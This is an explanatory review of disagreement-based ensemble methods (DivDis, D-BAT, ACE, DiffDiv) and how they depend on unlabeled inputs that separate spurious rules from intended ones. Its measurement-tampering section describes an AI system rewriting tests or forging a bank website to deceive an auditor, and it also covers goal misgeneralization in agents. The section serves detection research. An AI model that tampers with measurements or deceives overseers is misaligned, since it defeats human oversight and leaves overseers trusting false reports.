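# The dependence of disagreement-based ensembles on foreseen deployment inputs

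## How disagreement-based ensembles use unlabeled inputs

A disagreement-based ensemble is a set of machine-learning models trained to give the same answers on labeled training data and different answers on a second, unlabeled set of inputs. Researchers developed the technique because models often learn a rule that works throughout their training data but fails on new kinds of input. Training several models to disagree reveals alternative rules before anyone relies on one of them. This works only if someone supplies inputs on which those rules give different answers.

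### Rules that the labels cannot tell apart

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both label every training image correctly. Each rule is a hypothesis, a mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained model might have learned. Data is underspecified when several hypotheses fit it equally well. A picture of a cow in the desert would be a separating input for the two rules, since they give different answers on it, but the training data contains no such picture.

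The problem also occurs in real data. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

This problem is worse when the training data contains no exceptions. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on the "wrong" background, and several correction methods work by giving such exceptions extra weight. Lee and colleagues deleted the exceptions, leaving a complete spurious correlation, in which an unintended feature (the background) predicts the label perfectly throughout the training data. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on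 the subgroup of test images where the model does worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0%. Group DRO, a reweighting method, had no exceptions to reweight and scored 47.1%, no better than guessing.

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for getting the coin, but trained them on levels where it was always at the far right end. The agents could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level, and pursuing either goal earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization,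 in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, meaning one that produces the intended behaviour in training but is not the intended goal.

Proxies other than "reach the end" also fitted. An agent heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would have behaved much the same, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". So a level that separates one pair of goals may not separate another.

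Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond agents trained on rewards. They argue that misgeneralization can happen whenever two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown letters whose values the model had to request. The samples fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something before answering" equally well. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?"

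Unlabeled inputs enter the CoinRun case with a later study, *CoinRun* (2023). A standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the study suggests that the small gap may reflect nothing more than better avoidance of monsters and lava. Another agent used a disagreement-based method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) and went on learning in the levels with the moved coin, without any reward information from them. In a situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. It had access to levels in which the two goals part, and the standard agent did not. (A proxy that parts from the intended goal only under some rare or future condition would leave no such levels to collect.)

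### Diversify, then choose

Lee and colleagues use two stages. The diversifying stage trains a small number of hypotheses to all fit the labels but disagree on a set of unlabeled inputs, called the unlabeled set. These inputs are usually out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data contains none of their kind. The choosing stage then picks one hypothesis using a little extra information, such as the true label of a single picture of a cow in the desert.

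In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) regard diversifying as the critical stage because no selection procedure can recover the intended hypothesis if training did not produce it.

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits the training data, so the members of an ordinary ensemble, which are trained separately, tend to learn the same one. When the Waterbirds training set had no birds on the "wrong" background, an ordinary ensemble of two models reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and using a few extra labels to choose the better model raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues built, reached 82.4% using unlabeled validation images that did include such birds.

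### The two basic losses

A loss is a number that training reduces. DivDis and its contemporary D-BAT combine a standard loss for errors on the labeled data with a second loss that measures how similar the models' predictions are on the unlabeled data.

DivDis uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, one for each hypothesis. For every pair of heads $i$ and $j$, training lowers

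$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is head $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is its prediction on an input from the unlabeled set. $p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)$ is how often each combination of the two heads' predictions occurs across that set, and $p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ is how often each combination would occur if the predictions were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart these two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. The result is the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much can be inferred about one head's prediction from the other's.

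A set of 100 unlabeled pictures might contain 25 for each combination of animal and background. If both heads classify by background, they answer "cow" on the same 50 pictures and "camel" on the other 50, and the mutual information between their answers is log 2, or about 0.69. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each combination of answers occurs 25 times and the mutual information is zero.

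A head could also bring the loss to zero by predicting "cow" for every unlabeled picture. DivDis therefore has an optional term that pulls each head's overall mix of predictions towards proportions fixed in advance, such as those of the training labels. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the mutual information and this optional term count relative to errors on the labeled data.

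D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains separate models one after another. The first, $h_1$, learns from the labeled data in the usual way. The second, $h_2$, learns from the same labeled data but pays a penalty on each unlabeled input $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\big(p_{h_1,\tilde{x}}^{(0)}\, p_{h_2,\tilde{x}}^{(1)} + p_{h_1,\tilde{x}}^{(1)}\, p_{h_2,\tilde{x}}^{(0)}\big)$$

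Here $p_{h,\tilde{x}}^{(y)}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to label $y$ on input $\tilde{x}$. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label independently from its own probabilities. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.71. The penalty falls to about 0.20 if $h_2$ instead gives 0.9 to label 0, which raises the sum to 0.82. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to errors on the labeled data.

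D-BAT relies on a worst-case argument. The right labels on the new inputs are unknown, but if the true rule is one of those that fit the training data, the error of $h_1$ on the new inputs cannot exceed its distance from the most different rule that also fits. D-BAT trains $h_2$ to try to find that rule.

The two groups define diversity differently. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a head that outputs the exact reverse of another on the unlabeled set disagrees with it completely while relying on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong measure, because exact opposites have maximal mutual information and so count as no more diverse than two identical models under the DivDis loss. Their objection holds when animal and background conflict in every unlabeled picture, since the two rules we want are then opposites, but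 not when they conflict in half of the pictures. Each loss thus assumes a certain disagreement rate, which is the share of the unlabeled set on which two hypotheses differ. DivDis assumes about half, and D-BAT assumes all of it. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present ACE, a method for image and text classifiers, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE instead takes a lower bound on this rate as a setting and pushes the models apart only on the inputs where they already differ most.

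### What no disagreement loss can separate

The choice of loss matters less than a definition in the DivDis paper. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the unlabeled set. Lee and colleagues treat two functions $f$ and $g$ as equivalent when

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}$$

Disagreement-based ensembles use a set $\mathcal{D}$ of unlabeled inputs to make the problem smaller. Infinitely many functions may fit the labeled data, but with $n$ unlabeled inputs and two possible labels, there are at most $2^n$ ways to label $\mathcal{D}$, and an ensemble only has to cover those.

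DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all compute disagreement only from the models' outputs on $\mathcal{D}$. If $g$ gives the same probabilities as $f$ on every input in $\mathcal{D}$, replacing $f$ with $g$ anywhere in the ensemble leaves the disagreement loss unchanged. Matching final answers is not enough, because the losses use probabilities. Any other quantity that depends only on outputs on $\mathcal{D}$ has the same limitation, so distinguishing $f$ from $g$ requires an input on which their outputs differ.

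In their image experiments, Benoit and colleagues expect both DivDis and D-BAT to fall to chance-level accuracy as the spurious rule comes to match the true rule across the whole unlabeled set, because pushing for disagreement on those inputs cannot separate the two rules. The bias towards simplicity and the random starting weights will then determine which rule training produces, as they do without an unlabeled set.

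### A case with two features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove a theorem (their Theorem 3.1) that shows all of this with four possible inputs. Each input has a colour $C$ and a shape $S$, each either 0 or 1. The two always match in training, so only (0,0), with label 0, and (1,1), with label 1, occur. Exactly four rules for predicting 0 or 1 fit those labels: predict the value of the colour, predict the value of the shape, predict 1 only when both features are 1, or predict 1 when at least one is. The theorem concerns the colour rule and the shape rule.

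| Input (C, S) | In training | Colour rule | Shape rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes, label 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes, label 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose $h_1$ has learned the colour rule, and the unlabeled set contains the two mixed pairs in equal numbers. The D-BAT penalty then comes to

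$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\log P_2(Y{=}0 \mid C{=}1, S{=}0) - \log P_2(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}0, S{=}1)\big)$$

where $P_2$ is the probability that $h_2$ gives to a label $Y$. The expression is smallest when both probabilities equal 1, so $h_2$ has to answer 0 on (1,0) and 1 on (0,1). The labels already fix its answers on (0,0) and (1,1). Put together, the four answers are the shape column of the table.

If the unlabeled set instead contains a thousand more copies of (0,0) and (1,1), all four rules give the same output on every copy, so the penalty doesn't depend on which rule $h_2$ follows, no matter how many copies are added. The penalty is still not zero, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree on every copy, but $h_2$ can lower it only by becoming less accurate or less confident on inputs whose labels are already known.

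If (0,1) is the only mixed pair, the penalty moves $h_2$ off the colour rule but leaves the shape rule and the "either" rule tied, because both answer 1 on that pair. Breaking the tie requires (1,0).

Pagliardini and colleagues write that their proof "crucially relies" on an unlabeled set in which the features occur in new combinations, which they call counterfactual correlations. They also tested a setting close to the theorem's, using handwritten digits whose colour and shape both identified the digit in training. On test digits with random colours, a model trained the ordinary way got 12.3% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. D-BAT got 90.2% right, using unlabeled images drawn from the same randomly coloured digits.

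Separating inputs do not guarantee success, however. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the unlabeled inputs from the training inputs is easier than learning a new feature. In that case $h_2$ can keep the colour rule on anything that resembles the training data and reverse it on everything else. With only four possible inputs, doing this is equivalent to using the shape rule. With real images, the unlabeled inputs may differ from the training inputs in many incidental ways, so $h_2$ may use those differences to decide when to reverse the colour rule, without learning shape.

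## The view that unlabeled deployment inputs are easy enough to collect

In the four-input example, D-BAT finds the shape rule only because someone put both mixed pairs into the unlabeled set. Developers of disagreement-based methods think such inputs are usually easy enough to supply. Lee and colleagues call access to unlabeled inputs from the deployment setting a "mild additional assumption" and a "modest cost". Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, has built demonstrations in which a batch of new inputs is enough to expose a wrong rule.

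### Why the assumption may be mild

Unlabeled inputs are far easier to collect than labels. A hospital produces tissue images every day as part of its work, but a pathologist has to examine each one before anyone can label it. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Camelyon17-WILDS, a tumour-detection benchmark with 455,954 labeled images and 600,030 unlabeled ones from a hospital that supplied none of the labeled images. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on test images from outside the training hospitals, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabeled images.

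The unlabeled set also narrows the learner's search to differences between classifiers that would change an answer somebody receives. Two classifiers that fit the cow and camel pictures could differ on many images that nobody will submit, such as random noise or cows drawn in crayon. If they agree on every input received in deployment, it makes no practical difference which one the learner chooses. This argument holds only if the unlabeled set is a fair sample of deployment inputs.

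DivDis still needs some labels for choosing a hypothesis, but very few. Lee and colleagues prove that the best of $N$ heads can be found, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best. With two heads whose error rates differ by 0.5, about 35 labels give 95% confidence. The size of the network does not enter the formula. Labeling the inputs on which the heads disagree most is cheaper still. In an experiment on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, one such label was enough. Lee and colleagues add that earlier methods for handling spurious correlations already use labeled target data to tune their settings, so DivDis does not need a kind of information that its rivals do without.

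### What access to the inputs buys

The clearest evidence is the Waterbirds comparison, in which DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 36.0% for one with the selection stage added. Labels alone were a poor substitute for the unlabeled images in another comparison too, where DivDis used four labeled target images and did better than two other methods trained on up to 128. The advantage also held for text. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to appear in the contradictions. When Lee and colleagues made that link perfect in the training data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, against 40.5% for the best of the three other methods they tried.

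In all of these tests with a complete correlation, however, the unlabeled set was the benchmark's own target validation set. The builders of Waterbirds had already included birds on the "wrong" background, so nobody had to collect them. Lee and colleagues describe the setting as close to transductive learning, in which a learner sees the test inputs during training. The Waterbirds result therefore shows how much separating inputs help someone who already has them, but not how hard they are to collect.

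The chest X-rays are closer to a real collection problem, and DivDis improved only slightly on ordinary training there. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranked a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain above a healthy one. Ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737. Pseudo-labeling, which trains a model on its own guesses about unlabeled data, scored 0.721. Lee and colleagues also sampled the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain and half did not. Collecting inputs this way takes more work, because someone has to know in advance that drains might mislead the classifier and then identify which images contain them.

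### Using new inputs to see what a classifier has learned

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman write that new inputs can also show people what an existing classifier has learned. They recreated an apocryphal story in which the Pentagon trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and later found that it had learned to recognise the weather. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and trained an image classifier that separated the two groups perfectly.

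Leask and colleagues then simulated deployment with a second, unlabeled collection in which brightness predicted tanks less reliably. They sorted 30 of these pictures by the classifier's confidence that each showed a tank. The pictures no longer divided cleanly, and many at the "tank" end showed only forest.

Aligned AI's algorithm used the unlabeled pictures to produce a second hypothesis about what the labels meant. Leask and colleagues then picked out the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most. The old classifier labeled one as a tank and the other as forest, and the new classifier did the reverse. These two pictures were enough to show a person that the first hypothesis tracked brightness and the second tracked tanks. The new classifier also sorted the unlabeled pictures correctly.

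Leask and colleagues report no accuracy figures and do not describe the algorithm, so their demonstration is more an illustration than a measurement. They also knew about the brightness problem when they assembled the second collection. But in the story as they quote it, the Pentagon was suspicious without knowing what was wrong, and the new photographs it commissioned still exposed the fault. This is the strongest argument for simply collecting more inputs, which works if the misleading feature happens to vary among the new ones.

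The ACE agent in *CoinRun* received images from the first 50 time-steps of 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, a tiny sample compared with the 200 million steps used to train the standard agent. A person then picked one of the agent's two hypotheses, and the agent trained for 100,000 steps in such levels with that hypothesis as its reward. Afterwards, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

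### Detecting tampered measurements

In some alignment problems, overseers routinely get deployment inputs. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies one such problem, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. Its overseers would have all of its code and test results, but they would not know which passes were genuine.

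Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built datasets with two parts. The trusted set contains cases simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. The untrusted set contains harder cases, some of which involve tampering, and a detector gets no true labels for them during training. Every measurement is positive in both real and fake positives, but the good outcome happened only in the real ones. The detector's task is to score real positives above fake ones.

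One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber's code replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, while the protector's code has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

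The hypotheses "the diamond is in the vault" and "all three measurements are positive" fit the trusted set equally well. They disagree on fake positives, where all three measurements are positive but the diamond is not in the vault. Roger and colleagues included about 2,000 fake positives among the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training.

For a second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target. In each story, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. GPT-4 also predicted what each check would find. In some stories the AI system plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website.

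Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on both datasets, using the trusted set as labeled data and the untrusted set, without its measurements, as unlabeled data. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. This suited the version of ACE they chose, which assumes that the hypotheses differ on at least 10% of the unlabeled set and is sensitive to that setting. They also had ACE encourage disagreement in only one direction, since tampering can make a bad outcome look good but, in this benchmark, never occurs when the outcome really is good. The intended hypothesis is therefore the one that answers "no" wherever the two differ, so no labels were needed to choose between them.

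The score in these tests is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond programs, ACE came within 1% of the best method. On the stories, it clearly beat the simple baselines but did worse than the best method. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

In the tests by Daniels and colleagues, the best method on both datasets was probing for evidence of tamper, which Roger and colleagues had proposed. It scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. It relies on failed tampering. If someone tampers with two measurements out of three, the third may still be negative, and the inconsistency suggests that something odd has happened. The method trains a simple classifier on the internal activations of a language model that has been trained to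 predict the measurements. The classifier learns to tell untrusted cases with inconsistent measurements from trusted cases, and is meant to recognise successful tampering too.

ACE does not use inconsistent measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could help against an AI system careful enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. They did not test this. Roger and colleagues built two other datasets in which failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, but Daniels and colleagues did not run ACE on either. They also point out a difficulty that the image benchmarks mostly lack: all of the untrusted cases are harder than the trusted ones, which gives the hypotheses more opportunity to disagree where they should agree.

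Measurement tampering is a good example for those who think deployment inputs are easy to collect, because the AI system's own work provides the unlabeled set and people lack only the labels. But Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data by hand instead of training a system that tampers. In real use, the collected work would contain fake positives only if the system had already tampered successfully.

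### Misleading features in language-model data

Even an unlabeled set full of separating inputs may not lead a learner to the intended rule. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested cases like this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a project with Anthropic. They studied ways to get a language model to distinguish true statements from false ones on tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels. One hope was that an ensemble would contain the right rule even when the most obvious rule was wrong.

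Their ensembles were made of probes, each of which gives a statement a truth score by measuring the model's internal activations along one direction. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the directions along which the activations varied most (found by principal component analysis). They then added up the probes' scores, either reversing any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples, or giving more weight to probes that did well on an easy labeled task about which of two numbers is larger. They did not train the probes to disagree, so these were closer to ordinary ensembles than to DivDis or ACE.

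In the first test, the model Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one of the solutions at random, so "pick the solution with the feature" and "pick the correct solution" gave different answers on about half of the problems, which made separating inputs abundant.

| Feature added to one solution at random | Change in accuracy for most methods |
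|---|---|
| A professor's support for its answer | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind had similarly argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in a model's activations, which may not be knowledge.

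Features that occur naturally in the data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were correct. Every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Here the PCA ensembles failed too, giving answers that matched the comments' toxicity at least about as well as their explicitness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarize the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and conclude that ensembles help "occasionally (but not reliably)".

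DivDis or ACE might have done better, because they keep their hypotheses separate and then choose among them. Canavan and colleagues added their probes' scores together, so a hundred probes that did not track the truth could have outweighed a single probe that did.

Collected data may also contain very few examples of the failure that matters. In another test, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them without labels scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences over malicious ones (guessing would score 0.5). A probe trained only on the number-comparison task scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

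Choosing among hypotheses also requires labels. Lee and colleagues include "a few corresponding labels" in the cost they consider modest, and an expert can provide them for birds or tumours. On tasks beyond human ability, people may be unable to provide even a few. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody would have correct answers to check the detector against, and they warn that its failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic.

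## The view that borrowed, perturbed or generated inputs can stand in

Collecting deployment inputs takes time, and before a system's first deployment there may be none to collect. Some researchers think the unlabeled set can consist of substitutes that don't resemble deployment inputs, as long as they show the relevant features in combinations that the training data lacks. For example, pictures of goats on sand might lead a second classifier away from the background rule even if no pictures of cows in the desert are available yet.

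Theorem 3.1, the four-input result, gives this view some support because its proof does not depend on where the two mixed pairs came from. Pagliardini and colleagues also state that the unlabeled set can differ from the data the model will later be used on. Researchers have borrowed substitutes from other datasets, made them by slightly changing training inputs, and produced them with generative models, with quite different results.

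### Inputs borrowed from another dataset

On three tasks, Pagliardini and colleagues kept the test images the same and changed only the unlabeled images, drawing them from the test distribution in one run and from a different distribution in the other.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled images matching the test | D-BAT, borrowed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
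| MNIST–Fashion pairs | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST–CIFAR pairs | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

Each MNIST–Fashion image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress. In training, each digit always appears with the same garment, so either half of the image predicts the label. In the test images, the garment determines the label and the digit is random. The MNIST–CIFAR images are built the same way, with photographs of cars and trucks in place of the garments. Random guessing would score 50% on both test sets.

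For the borrowed sets, Pagliardini and colleagues kept the 0s and 1s but joined them to pictures of clothing other than coats and dresses, or of frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. These images contain the misleading feature but not the intended one.

A 0 joined to a sandal may work as a separating input even though "coat or dress?" has no right answer for a sandal. A trained classifier gives some answer to every picture, and one that has learned the outlines of garments will probably respond to the sandal's outline more than to the digit. The penalty discourages the second model from following the digit, and the labeled images leave the garment as the main alternative. This would explain why borrowing can work, though the experiments do not test the explanation directly.

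The benefit of borrowed images varies a lot. They kept about 86% of D-BAT's gain over ordinary training on the garments, about 66% on the tumours and about 34% on the vehicles. The vehicle result is an improvement in generalization, as Pagliardini and colleagues say, but the classifier was still right only 58% of the time on a two-way choice, so it had learned little about distinguishing cars from trucks.

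The tumour experiment is the closest to what a developer might do in practice. Camelyon17 uses different hospitals for training, validation and testing. The borrowed images were unlabeled ones from the validation hospital, and they showed the same kind of tissue as the test images. The 88.8% result shows that borrowed images can help even when nobody has arranged for them to contain particular combinations of features. It does not show which differences between hospitals were responsible.

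Two other tasks add less evidence than they seem to. On the coloured digits, D-BAT scored 90.1% with borrowed images, almost exactly what it scored with matching ones, but the task with borrowed images was easier. Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from training and testing and used them, in random colours, as the unlabeled set. Ordinary training also did better on this version than on the original, scoring 27.1%, as one might expect with five possible answers instead of ten.

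Office-Home, the other task, has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday item. The models were trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. With artworks as the borrowed set, the better D-BAT model scored 51.7%, the same as ordinary training. Combining the two models' predictions gave 54.5%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary ensemble. Using images that matched the test photographs made little difference here either.

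All of these figures also depend on labels that someone with only borrowed images might not have. Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better of the two models by its accuracy on labeled validation images. In the paired tasks, those images had random digits, like the test images. On Camelyon17, they also used labeled validation images to choose $\alpha$, the weight on the disagreement penalty. Daniels and colleagues argue more generally that neither D-BAT nor DivDis comes with a principled way to choose settings. They choose ACE's settings using its loss on held-out data, which requires no labels from the new distribution.

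### Small changes to existing inputs

Borrowing requires a suitable second dataset. Pagliardini and colleagues also describe a way to make unlabeled inputs out of the training data. Starting from an input $x$, they search for a small change $\delta$ that makes the two models disagree as much as possible:

$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{A}_{x+\delta}(h_1, h_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the D-BAT penalty from before, now computed on the altered input, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Each step of the search computes the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, moves the input slightly in that direction, and pulls it back if the total change exceeds $\epsilon$. The technique comes from adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and then train on them.

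Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT on a toy problem with red and blue points in a plane, with altered points as the unlabeled set. A single vertical line separates the colours, and so does a more complicated boundary that uses the points' vertical positions. Ordinary training finds the single line, but D-BAT's second model found the more complicated boundary.

Each input in this problem consists of only two numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions, and a rule might use either one. Altering an input therefore produces a new combination of these features, and a large enough change can easily move the point into a region where the two boundaries give different answers.

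According to Pagliardini and colleagues, searching for input changes that maximize disagreement does not work for deep networks with complex, high-dimensional inputs such as photographs. These networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that such a change is nearly always easy to find.

The sensitivity can come from many small changes adding up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and each input may change by at most 0.01. With two inputs, the score can move by 0.0002. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so if all the changes push the score the same way, it can move by about 15. That is enough to reverse a confident answer, though a person might not notice any difference in the picture. Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but small changes can add up in them too.

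Two classifiers that both rely on grass can therefore give opposite answers to a slightly altered picture of a cow in a field. The penalty on that picture is then low, and learning about cows would not improve the second model's score. Raising $\epsilon$ would not obviously help, because the search makes whatever changes lower the penalty fastest, whether or not they are meaningful, and moving the cow to a desert would be a very slow way to lower it.

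### Images generated by a diffusion model

A generative model might be able to make pictures that are both new and recognisable. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues proposed using such a model to supply the unlabeled set. They developed the idea further in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), where they call the method DiffDiv.

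They used diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to remove noise. During training, the computer mixes each image $x$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \eta, \qquad \alpha_t = \cos(\pi t / 2)$$

The number $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha_t$ here is the share of the original image that remains, not D-BAT's weight. At $t = 0$ the image is intact, and at $t = 1$ only noise is left. A neural network learns to estimate $x$ from $z_t$. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and gradually removes it, here over 250 steps.

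Scimeca and colleagues trained diffusion models on three datasets in which every feature of interest predicted the label perfectly. In ColorDSprites, which contains simple coloured shapes, colour, orientation, size and shape each identified the same three classes. Ethnicity, gender and age were perfectly correlated in the face photographs of UTKFace, as were pale skin and an oval face in those of CelebA. The training images numbered 34,998, 1,634 and 2,914 respectively, and none broke the pattern.

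The diffusion models generated samples that broke the correlations in their training data, including hearts in colours that no heart had in training, and female children although gender and age had always varied together. Scimeca and colleagues, who did not filter or edit the samples, suggest that diffusion models can represent several visual features separately even when those features always vary together in the data.

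The number of new combinations the diffusion model produced depended heavily on how much it had been trained. Scimeca and colleagues measured this on the coloured shapes by training a nearly perfect classifier on the full dataset and counting how many samples showed a new combination at each stage. They describe an early "burn-in" interval, when the model produces many new combinations but its images do not yet look like the real data. In the next, "originative" interval, it produces fewer new combinations, but the images are more realistic. In the last, "exact" interval, it reproduces the training distribution almost perfectly and mostly stops producing new combinations.

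So the method depends on stopping the diffusion model's training before it has finished learning. A developer without the full dataset could not count new combinations this way. Scimeca and colleagues suggest monitoring the ensemble instead and stopping when its diversity has risen most for the smallest loss of accuracy.

For the main comparison they took 3,000 images from each diffusion model and trained ensembles of 100 classifiers with the loss

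$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$$

The first term counts errors on the real labeled images. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards disagreement on the generated images. The experiments covered five versions of the second term, one of which adapts the mutual-information loss from DivDis. Other ensembles used real images with new combinations instead of generated images, or had no disagreement term.

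The generated images produced almost as much diversity as the real ones, with a difference almost always within 5%. Both typically produced over 50% more diversity than training without disagreement. But diversity is only useful if some of the models stop relying on the shortcut. The next table shows how many models out of 100 relied mainly on another feature, as a range across the five losses.

| Dataset and shortcut | No disagreement | Real images | Generated images |
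|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, colour | 0 | 1 to 16 | 4 to 11 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 0 | 6 to 38 | 2 to 23 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 0 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 9 |

In every case, most of the models kept using the shortcut. The method may still work, because the choosing stage needs only one good hypothesis and generated images did sometimes move a useful number of models off the shortcut. On the face data, they did so less often than real images.

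Even these numbers may overstate the effect. Scimeca and colleagues assign each model to the feature whose test set it does best on, so a model that has become bad at predicting every feature can count as having left the shortcut. On CelebA, the three losses that moved the most models off the shortcut with generated images also cut average accuracy on ordinary images from 85.7% to between 65.0% and 67.2%, when guessing would give about 50%. The mutual-information loss left accuracy at 85.7% and moved no models. Accuracy on the features that the models had previously ignored rose, but only by about 0.5% to 8% on average.

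The results also changed between versions of the work. In the earlier version, a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence led 46 of 100 models away from relying on ethnicity, but average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 58.8%. In the later version, the same type of loss did so for only 6 models, and accuracy was 83.7%.

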